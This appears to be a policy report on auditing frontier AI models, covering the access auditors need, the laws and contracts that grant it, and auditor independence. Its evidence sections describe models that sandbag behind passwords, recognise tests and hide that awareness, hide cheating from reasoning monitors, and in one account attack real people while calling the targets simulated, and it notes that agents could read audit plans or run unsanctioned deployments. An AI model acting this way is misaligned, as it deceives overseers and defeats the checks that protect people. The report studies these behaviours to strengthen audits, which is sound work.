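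Newer evidence isn't encouraging for the tools, though. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied unexpected behaviour they had found in models rather than planted there. They asked AI agents to predict how a change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript. The study dates from August 2026, so the result is hard to attribute to outdated tools.

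For an open-ended search, the auditor should therefore get good prompting tools first. These results don't prove that the activations lack the information. Goyal and colleagues extracted a lot of information from a single layer once they had labelled examples and a narrow question. Searching activations for a problem that nobody has described is much harder.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model sandbags when it hides an ability during a test. This is a particular worry in audits of dangerous capabilities, because a model that appears too weak to be dangerous may face fewer safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a game that happens to separate reading a model from changing it.

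A red team built five models. Two sandbagged, doing worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless. The red team also gave some models odd but innocent habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run probes on activations, but could not train the models or use gradients. In a second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models.

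The blue team did badly in both phases. Without fine-tuning, it classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly accused all three harmless models of sandbagging. With fine-tuning, it found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

Black-box methods failed against sandbaggers that had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, because a good imitation looks like real weakness. Probes, which need access to model internals, did better and correctly signalled deception in one sandbagger across many tasks. But they also gave false alarms on the innocent habits, and the blue team found their results hard to interpret and trust.

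Fine-tuning worked best. After training on a single correct answer from the same test, every sandbagger showed its full ability. Training on other tasks did not work. The harmless models sometimes improved too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less to an auditor who mainly wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because the score after fine-tuning measures that whether or not the model was sandbagging before.

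Fine-tuning is the more useful method for this question. Charnock and colleagues place it at AL2, a level below full activations, but a read-only arrangement would rule it out.

The game was small, with one blue team and sandbaggers built from a single base model. Taylor and colleagues also warn that abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from a model that deliberately underperforms without being trained to.

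### Models that recognise a test

Most of these experiments rely on the assumption that the model behaves in the audit as it would elsewhere. That assumption may fail if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, because it might then behave well only during the test.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported figures from the findings in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. The 96% figure doesn't measure how often considering this changed what the model did.

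An auditor with raw reasoning traces can notice this awareness when the model writes it down, but the model may not do so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The model before it identified 72% and disclosed its awareness in 11%. Models can also now do more reasoning without writing it down. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Suspecting a test takes far less thought than solving such problems, so a model could do it without leaving anything in the trace.

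This is the best argument for supplementing traces with internals, and Anthropic has acted on it. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored how far an internal sense of being tested had shaped the model's choices. The judge linked this sense to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The objection is strong, because the 43% figure doesn't show whether the model would have behaved worse if it hadn't suspected a test.

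Reading activations can't fill that gap, because an auditor records them during the test. If a model is honest only because it suspects it is being tested, a deception probe will correctly find no deception. Cywiński and colleagues saw something similar when their models refused direct questions without retrieving the secret.

An auditor could check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by suppressing its internal signal that it is being tested, running the same task again and comparing the results. This requires permission to alter the model's activations, and altering them can create false evidence. In AuditBench, steering models towards honesty by adding a fixed pattern to their activations often made them report faults they didn't have. The investigator's success rate was 22.3% with steering, compared with 35.5% with chat alone.

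Records partly solve the problem that a model may behave differently when it detects an audit. The model can't change what was in its training data, and logs of ordinary use show how it behaved when nobody was testing it. However, it could have mistaken ordinary use for a test and behaved accordingly.

Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in safety tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because the models were better trained or because they were aware of being tested. The question is still open even though Anthropic can inspect its own models in any way it likes.

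If a model suspects it is being tested (evaluation awareness), a good result deserves much less weight than a bad one. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

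### Choosing the access

The table lists the least access that gave a useful answer in these experiments. No direct test supports the last row, which rests on the argument above. Most of the other evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately altered, so an auditor of a frontier model may need more access.

| Audit question | Least sufficient access | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
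| Does a classifier treat two groups differently on average? | Answers only, with enough queries for the precision required | Why the gap exists, or gaps between groups the auditor did not compare |
| Did this response really come from this query? | Raw scores and activations, including the earliest layer | Whether the developer invented the activations too |
| Is the model telling a kind of lie for which the auditor has examples? | Activations from the layer nearest the output, with labelled transcripts | Whether it tells other kinds of lie |
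| Does the model have a hidden goal or habit that nobody has described? | Queries with prefilling and control of the user's turn; a sample of the training data if those find nothing | That no hidden goal exists |
| How capable is a model that may be sandbagging? | Fine-tuning on correct answers from the same test | Whether a model that improves was hiding the ability or has just learned it |
| Does the model suspect a test? | Raw reasoning traces; activations if the traces don't mention it | Whether the suspicion changed its behaviour |
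| Would the model behave the same without that suspicion? | Permission to alter activations, or logs of ordinary use | Whether the alteration itself caused the change, or whether the model also suspected a test in ordinary use |

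## Laws, pledges and contracts that give auditors access

Auditors must persuade or compel developers to grant the access they need. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has the strongest power to compel access, but auditors in general do not have that power. Illinois will give auditors a narrower right from 2028. Elsewhere in the United States, auditors depend on promises and contracts.

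### The Commission's power over AI models

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, evaluate a model. It may do this to check a developer's compliance when the documents it has requested aren't enough, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. The power applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. Under the consolidated text on the Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission can request access through an API, the interface that software uses to query a model, or through other technical means, "including source code". Each request must state the reasons for it, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

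That wording left the depth of access unclear, because a model's source code contains neither its weights nor its activations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, clarifies most of this. Access may include the weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". That last phrase seems to cover both recording and overwriting activations, which are part of a model's state while it runs, although the regulation doesn't use the word "activations". The Commission can also ask for all the access that the developer's own employees have.

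Several smaller provisions address ways a developer could formally comply but still obstruct the evaluation. The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, and the developer must make sure that technical limits don't seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal the evaluators' tests. But the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so a developer could presumably object to handing over weights if queries would answer the question.

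A developer that refuses faces fines under Article 101 of the Act, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. If it sees an urgent risk of serious harm and an apparent breach of the Act, it can order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market, before opening formal proceedings.

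Outside auditors can use these powers only if the Commission appoints them as experts. In judging their independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with the developer in question or another developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but past work with developers may count against the groups that know frontier models best. They have learned about these models mostly through such work, as METR did under its non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI. A developer can object to an expert, giving reasons, but can't veto the appointment.

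### The Code of Practice

The Commission can't evaluate every model itself. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice covers routine outside testing. The Code is voluntary, and developers sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to bring in independent external evaluators, with some exceptions, give them "appropriate" access, and allow at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

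The developer chooses the evaluators, and an evaluator who gets too little access has no right under the Code to demand more. But the AI Office can require information from a developer under Article 91, with fines for incomplete or misleading answers, and can conduct its own evaluation if the information falls short, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. A signatory that gives its evaluators too little access therefore risks a closer inspection by the Office, which it can't refuse.

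### Illinois and the other states

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the requirement to companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. A company whose models all stay below the computing threshold does not need an audit, however capable those models are.

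The audit covers compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, which are developers' published plans for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor must get "all materials reasonably necessary" for this, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. The Act defines model weights, but only for its provisions on security and theft. Its audit provisions mention neither weights nor activations.

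Whether an auditor can insist on seeing a model's internals may therefore depend on what the developer promises in its framework. An auditor has a good argument for examining a monitor and the data it reads if the developer promised to monitor its models' activations for signs of deception, but a weak one if the developer promised only to run tests through an interface. This gives a developer that wants to keep auditors away from the internals a reason to promise less.

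The developer may also restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read materials on its premises. The auditor's report must describe the methods and the nature of the information reviewed, but the Act doesn't require a list of what the developer refused to show. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Illinois law, so an auditor who is refused access can't sue under it. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and trivial for the leading developers.

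The rest of the Illinois law closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Those two laws require developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, but not to undergo an annual audit. An auditor can check the published statements against other evidence, but neither law gives the auditor a right to see the material they are based on.

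Other state measures prepare for AI audits by addressing who may conduct them, but they don't require developers to give auditors access. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on several of the bills, describes two further California measures from 2026 in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 tells a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors.

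### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would go further than Illinois. It was introduced in July as H.R. 9925 and has sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass it before early January 2027.

The bill would require an annual compliance audit of developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor would get timely access to "all materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for the work. Including personnel improves on the Illinois text because, in Chiodo's experience, auditors most need access to people. "Systems" would probably cover a running model, although the access provisions don't name activations or weights.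 A developer that broke these rules would owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so withholding access for 30 days could cost $30 million.

A developer can pass a compliance audit by faithfully following a poor plan. For companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, the bill therefore adds a review of whether the plan is good enough. Only federally licensed organisations could do this review, and they would have to report at least every six months on the models the company uses internally and those it releases.

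The access terms for these licensed reviewers are also tighter. Security restrictions must be "narrowly tailored", and the reviewer's report must describe any material limit on scope, access or information. The report goes to the government and the developer at the same time. Officials would therefore learn of a serious refusal directly from the reviewer, which gives the developer a reason to grant generous access. However, the developer would still choose which licensed organisation to hire, so any licensing scheme would need to be good at judging whether reviewers are independent.

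### The White House accord

The best-known American commitment has no legal force. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

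The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. The statement lists six companies, with SpaceX in place of xAI. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. An auditor hired on time could start work a month before the standards are due.

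Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The December commitments also don't specify what auditors may see. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's company sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the point is sound. One company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm to query one model for a week, and another by giving its auditor access to the weights for a year.

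In August, the government and AI companies agreed on a separate voluntary arrangement for the government to review frontier models itself. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the arrangement's rules are not public, so outsiders can't compare its access terms with the others.

Of the instruments in the table, only the EU's access power expressly reaches a model's internals:

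| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who can demand access | To what | Are internals named? | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | In force | The Commission, which may appoint experts | The model, source code and servers, up to employee-level access | Yes, weights and the model's running state | Fines; interim measures in urgent cases |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Nobody; signatories appoint evaluators | "Appropriate" access | Not by the word "appropriate", which roughly means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk | Possible scrutiny under the AI Act |
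| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | The auditor the developer hires | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 53 | In force | No auditor | Published frameworks and reports only | Not applicable | No duty to admit auditors |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Hired auditors and licensed reviewers | Materials, records, personnel and systems | No | Up to $1 million a day for the annual audit |
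| White House accord | Voluntary | Nobody | Not specified | No | No legal penalty |

### What an access contract needs

For now, most audits rest on a contract between the auditor and the developer, including any that developers host in their own offices. The contract has to supply what the law leaves out, and the statutes offer some useful wording. It should cover at least these points:

- The systems, by name. The contract should list every model version the auditor may examine, including versions the company uses only internally, along with the records and the staff available for interview. It should also state what the auditor may copy or change, and start counting the agreed working days only when the access actually works.
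- Usable access. The EU regulation's ban on constraints that materially impede an evaluation is worth copying, with figures for the number of queries and the speed of the connection.
- A way to request more. Auditors often can't predict what they will need. An auditor who starts with queries may come to suspect that the model is hiding an ability, and then need permission to fine-tune it. The contract should name a person at the company who decides on such requests and set a deadline of a few days.
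- Reasons for refusal. The developer should give them in writing, and the auditor should be free to publish that a refusal occurred and what kind of material it concerned. The FRONTIER Act's rule on reporting limits is a good model.
- Safe harbour, a promise not to sue auditors or close their accounts for good-faith testing within the agreed scope. Auditors need it because a test that tries to draw dangerous instructions out of a model may break the developer's ordinary terms of use. A developer can waive only its own claims, so the clause offers no protection against prosecutors or third parties.
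- Payment and publication. Illinois forbids making payment depend on the audit's results, and any contract can do the same. The developer may need to remove trade secrets from the report, but it should have a fixed time to do so and no right to change or block the conclusions.
- Termination. If the developer can end the audit whenever it likes, it can stop one that is going badly. The contract should restrict termination to listed grounds, such as a serious security breach by the auditor. It should also let the auditor report that the audit ended early and publish the findings up to that point.

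A developer that wants a favourable report may accept all of this, but one with something to hide probably won't. An auditor with little bargaining power should prioritise the right to disclose refusals, because it lets readers judge the rest.

### The case for compulsory access and the case against

The main argument for requiring access by law is that a developer that suspects a serious problem in its own model has the strongest reason to keep auditors out, and without a law it can do so with few consequences. A legal requirement also makes audits comparable. If one company allows a week of queries and another allows a month of access to activations, a customer can't tell whether the difference in their results comes from the models or from the access. Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them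 to show that their processes work.

Developers' most serious objection is the risk of leaked weights, and a regulator with access to several companies' models would be an attractive target. To reduce this risk, Illinois lets companies keep all materials on their premises, and the EU requires appointed experts to maintain security protocols. But the EU regulation doesn't specify whether a copy of the weights may leave the developer's servers, and leaves such conditions to each decision. Developers have good reason to press the Commission on this point.

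They can also argue that compulsory audits are premature. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but few exist for frontier models. The Transparency Coalition, which favours audits, acknowledges that the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in 2023. Companies may therefore end up paying for audits of doubtful value. This is a good reason to write standards before 2028, but a weaker reason to have no audits, because writing the standards requires, among other things, experience with audits.

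Cost is a less convincing objection for the companies these laws cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that its basic level of audit would cost up to about $600,000, or 0.12% of revenue for the smallest company that would need an audit under the Illinois law. The revenue threshold exempts smaller developers, which Desai warns expensive requirements would shut out. Differing state rules are a more practical burden. Levi and colleagues see the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork, although it would let companies comply through an equivalent federal law if Congress passed one.

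The case for a compulsory right to audit is stronger than the case for compulsory access to internals in every audit. Where queries alone can answer the question, giving the auditor the weights would only add risk. A "reasonably necessary" standard suits this difference well, provided that someone other than the developer decides what is necessary. The Illinois audit provisions don't assign that decision to anyone, so an auditor who disagrees with the developer can complain to the Attorney General, state in the report what access was missing, or resign.

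## Separating the auditor from the developer and from the model

A law or a contract can give an auditor access, but the results may still be wrong if the developer influences the auditor or the model influences the evidence. Most writing on auditor independence concerns the developer, but the model's influence also matters because developers and auditors now use AI models to search records and grade transcripts, and the model under review may be one of them.

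### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1 is the main independence standard written for AI audits. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, published it in December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. AEF-1 includes a checklist that evaluators fill in about their own work.

SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies the standard. It asks for versions of the model without safety filters, and must state in its public report if it had too little access. It discloses any funding and other conflicts of interest, chooses its own methods, and controls the analysis and the text. Developers see the report before publication to identify confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove a result for being unfavourable.

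In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, with stricter terms for auditors who work inside a developer's offices. The letter, which has more than 100 signatories, rules out evaluators that frontier AI companies own or govern, or that do other significant business with them. Its conditions also include protection against retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues after an unflattering report.

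The Forum's members wrote AEF-1, the standard they apply to themselves, so its gaps matter. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies several. The tests below build on AEF-1 and fill some of these gaps.

| What to separate | Test |
|---|---|
| Payment | Would the auditor receive the same money after a damning report? How much of its income, including free use of models, comes from this developer? |
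| Choice of auditor | Could the developer drop this auditor, or hire a second one, without readers finding out? |
| Ownership and other business | Does the developer or a competitor own part of the auditor, or buy anything else from it? |
| Staff | In the past four years, has anyone on the audit worked for the developer or a competitor, advised them or discussed a job with them? |
| Questions | Can the auditor add a question that the developer would rather avoid? |
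| Conclusions | Who can change the final text? |

### Money and the choice of auditor

A flat fee doesn't depend on what the auditor finds, but the auditor may still soften a report to get the next contract. METR relies on donations instead of fees, but it accepts free access and tokens from companies it assesses. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer that withdrew them could disrupt that work too.

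Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected the project's design and some smaller decisions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but its admission is good evidence that refusing fees doesn't make an auditor independent, because the auditor still depends on developers for future access.

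A developer can distort the public record through its choice of auditor, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose three auditors each have a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. A developer that hires one gets a clean report 30% of the time. If it quietly hires all three and publishes only the best result, the chance rises to $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%, assuming the auditors' errors are independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors. Those terms would have to make developers disclose every audit they commission, including any they abandon.

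METR's report had a similar weakness. Any company could leave without public notice until it approved the release of its non-public information. Readers know which four companies stayed, but can't tell whether a fifth dropped out after seeing its results.

### Ownership and staff

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Ownership of the evaluator also matters, whether by the developer or by a competitor. AEF-1 bars the developer under review from controlling the evaluator, but Bak-Coleman points out that it doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Goodfire, one of the four groups assessing OpenAI, took investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. There is no public evidence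 that Anthropic controls Goodfire. A competitor's stake could make an auditor harsher, or make the developer less willing to show the auditor anything valuable.

The rule against other significant business is harder to apply. Anthropic's evaluators include Accenture, a large consulting firm. Such firms often help clients choose and install AI products, so readers need to know what other business Accenture does with Anthropic.

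The AEF-1 checklist includes a question about whether any evaluators "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman gives an example from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), where the checklist answer was "No" even though one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks, and Bak-Coleman's source is those disclosures, but someone who read only the checklist would have missed them. AEF-1 does also contain a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, though, which seems broad enough to cover a job offer.

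Other fields look further back for competing interests. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats them as relevant for 48 months, the source of the four-year figure in the table. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people moving between auditor and developer in either direction. These periods matter most for people leaving the auditor, since an evaluator who hopes the developer will hire them has a reason to please it now.

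*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) also describes wider ties between the Forum's members. Several get funding from donors associated with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, and the same people recur on their boards and staffs. A standard should make such connections visible, although these examples don't show that any connection changed a finding. Two auditors with the same donors and former colleagues provide less of a check on each other than two unconnected auditors would.

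### Questions and conclusions

A developer can get a favourable report from an honest auditor by asking a narrow question. Desai warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement if major risks fall outside the scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that auditors define their own measures and criteria, rather than just confirm the ones a company has picked.

Developers' control over the text varies even within METR's work. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its evaluation, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off on the final version. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could withhold their own non-public information but had no right to approve publication. The second arrangement is better, because readers can't tell whose judgement they are reading if the developer edits the document directly. A developer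 should still be able to correct factual errors, and the simplest safeguard is for it to send comments that the auditor can accept or reject.

### Keeping the reviewed model out of its own audit

Published independence rules cover this side less fully, although SecureBio has detailed rules for protecting its tests. Four tests cover the main risks.

| The reviewed model should not | Test |
|---|---|
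| Grade itself | Which model produced each score, and who checked a random sample? |
| Choose the records | Did the auditor draw the sample from a complete index, using its own random numbers? |
| Read the tests or notes | Can any copy of the model, including agents doing routine work for the developer, open the auditor's files? |
| Train on the findings | Does the auditor hold back similar tests that the developer has never seen? |

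A model that grades itself applies the same judgement twice. Suppose it deletes a user's files without asking because its training favoured finishing tasks quickly. If it then grades the transcript for harmful actions, it may well judge the deletion acceptable for the same reason, even without any deception.

Choosing which records the auditor sees can distort an audit more than grading them. If 1% of a million agent runs contain serious misbehaviour, an auditor who draws 500 at random has less than a 1% chance of seeing no bad runs. If a model first filters the runs for relevance and drops nine in ten of the bad ones, that chance rises to about 60%, and the auditor couldn't detect the problem from the sample. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests using AI-powered summaries to give auditors the substance of records that are too sensitive to share. This is sensible if the model under review doesn't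 write the summaries and the auditor can check them against some of the originals.

A model with access to the auditor's notes would be able to recognise the tests. Developers' internal agents can often search company documents as part of their ordinary work, so an audit plan in a shared folder could end up in an agent's input by accident. An agent could also conceivably search for the plan deliberately. METR concluded in the *Frontier Risk Report* that agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Auditors should therefore keep plans and notes on their own machines, under accounts that the developer's agents can't use.

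Training on audit findings is a harder problem, because developers should fix what auditors find. If the developer trains on the examples the auditor will use to check the fix, a pass is weak evidence that the fix worked. The model may also learn to hide the behaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning trace. Under strong optimisation pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped stating its intention in the trace.

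SecureBio has the most concrete published defences. It keeps some tasks entirely private and regularly compares scores on them with scores on the shared tasks. If a model got 80% on the shared tasks and 60% on equally hard private ones, the most likely explanation would be a leak. SecureBio's tests also contain canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text that make leaked copies easy to find. It reports results to developers as overall statistics so that they can't identify particular tasks and train on them, and it bars them from training on any part of its evaluations.

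These measures suit a test run before a release, but they are harder to apply when auditors watch training as it happens. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project at OpenAI that covers training, evaluations and internal use. If OpenAI acts on a finding in the second month, the model that Apollo Research studies in the third month is partly a product of the audit. The auditor would need a record of what it told the developer and when, and some tests that it had not yet revealed.

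### Auditors who use AI to review AI

Auditors can't avoid AI reviewers altogether, because there is too much for people to read. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The incident was so large that the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

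The hardest case is an auditor who uses the developer's own model. This may already have happened. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used free tokens from Anthropic, presumably for Claude, mostly to analyze data during its autumn assessment of the company. The developer's model may be the most capable one available, and using it keeps confidential records inside the company, whereas sending them to a competitor's model would be a serious breach of trust.

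An auditor who uses the developer's model to review transcripts faces two main risks. The developer may be able to read the auditor's prompts, which reveal what the auditor suspects, and the reviewing model may share the faults of the model under review. The second risk matters more when the model clears a transcript and nobody reads it, because any error stays hidden. A false alarm only wastes a few minutes if a person reads the transcripts that the model flags. An auditor can therefore use the developer's model to look for problems, but should not rely on it alone to conclude that there are none.

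*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the verdicts of AI judges with those of people, which gives a rough idea of how much the AI judges favoured their own answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave its own answers a win rate 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers considered their data too limited to establish a general bias. The judges were also rating helpful answers, not looking for misconduct, so the figures make self-preference plausible but can't be used to correct an audit's results.

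Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the errors of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or a similar design tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors when they came from different developers. Using another company's model as the reviewer should therefore reduce shared errors but not eliminate them.

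A small calculation shows why this matters. If the first reviewer misses a fraction $m$ of the bad transcripts, and the second misses a fraction $c$ of those that the first one missed, the two together miss

$$m \times c$$

Suppose the first reviewer misses 10% of the bad transcripts ($m = 0.1$). If an equally good second reviewer makes independent errors, that reviewer misses 10% of the ones the first missed ($c = 0.1$), and 1% of the bad transcripts get through. If the second reviewer instead misses half of the ones the first missed ($c = 0.5$), 5% get through. An auditor who assumed independence would then underestimate the misses by a factor of five.

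The auditor can measure $m$ and $c$ by planting transcripts with known problems among the real ones and counting how many each reviewer catches. The planted cases have to resemble the real problem, which is difficult if nobody knows what it looks like, so people should also read a random sample of the transcripts that the reviewers cleared. If they read 300 and find no problems, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the cleared transcripts are bad. This is evidence against a common fault, but a rare, catastrophic one could still be present, because 1% of a million transcripts is 10,000.

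As a compromise, the auditor could run an openly downloadable model from a different developer on a machine that the auditor controls inside the company's building. The records stay on site and the developer doesn't see the prompts. This model may be a less capable reviewer, which the auditor can check with the same planted transcripts.

### Audit code on the developer's machines

Frontier models usually stay on their developers' servers, so the auditor's tests often have to run there too. In principle, whoever controls the servers can copy the tests, recognise the auditor's traffic and treat it differently, or alter the results. Some of this could happen unintentionally, for example if routine logging stores the tests in a database that engineers later use as training data.

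Some of these risks are easy to reduce. The auditor can bring the questions at the last moment, keep the correct answers elsewhere and score the replies on its own computer. It can also repeat some tests through an ordinary customer account, if the same version is on sale, and compare the results. The contract can bar the developer from keeping logs of the session or require it to delete them, although deletion is hard for an outsider to confirm.

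Alternatively, the developer can bring its model to the auditor. The US standards institute NIST has launched a voluntary programme that tests AI models in a sequestered environment, on data that their developers haven't seen (NIST, 2026). NIST supplies the data and the measures, and does the scoring. This protects the tests well, but the developer has to trust someone else with its model. Companies whose weights are their most valuable asset are likely to refuse to hand over their best models. To test those models, the auditor will probably have to use the developer's machines and treat the tests as exposed to the developer once they have run.

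### Auditors with something to sell

Some auditors also offer tools. Apollo Research promotes a monitoring tool called Watcher, and Transluce offers Docent, which analyses the behaviour of AI agents. Both organisations are assessing OpenAI. Building such tools is a good way to acquire the skills needed for auditing, and having a product doesn't disqualify an auditor. The product matters if the audited developer buys it, might buy it or relies on it for the safeguards under review.

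These situations bias a report in different directions. An auditor that hopes to sell monitoring has a reason to find the developer's existing monitoring inadequate and, once the developer has bought the product, a reason to find it excellent. Desai makes a similar point about a firm that helped design the controls it now assesses. Disclosure isn't enough there, since readers can't tell how leniently the firm has judged its own work, so someone else should assess those controls.

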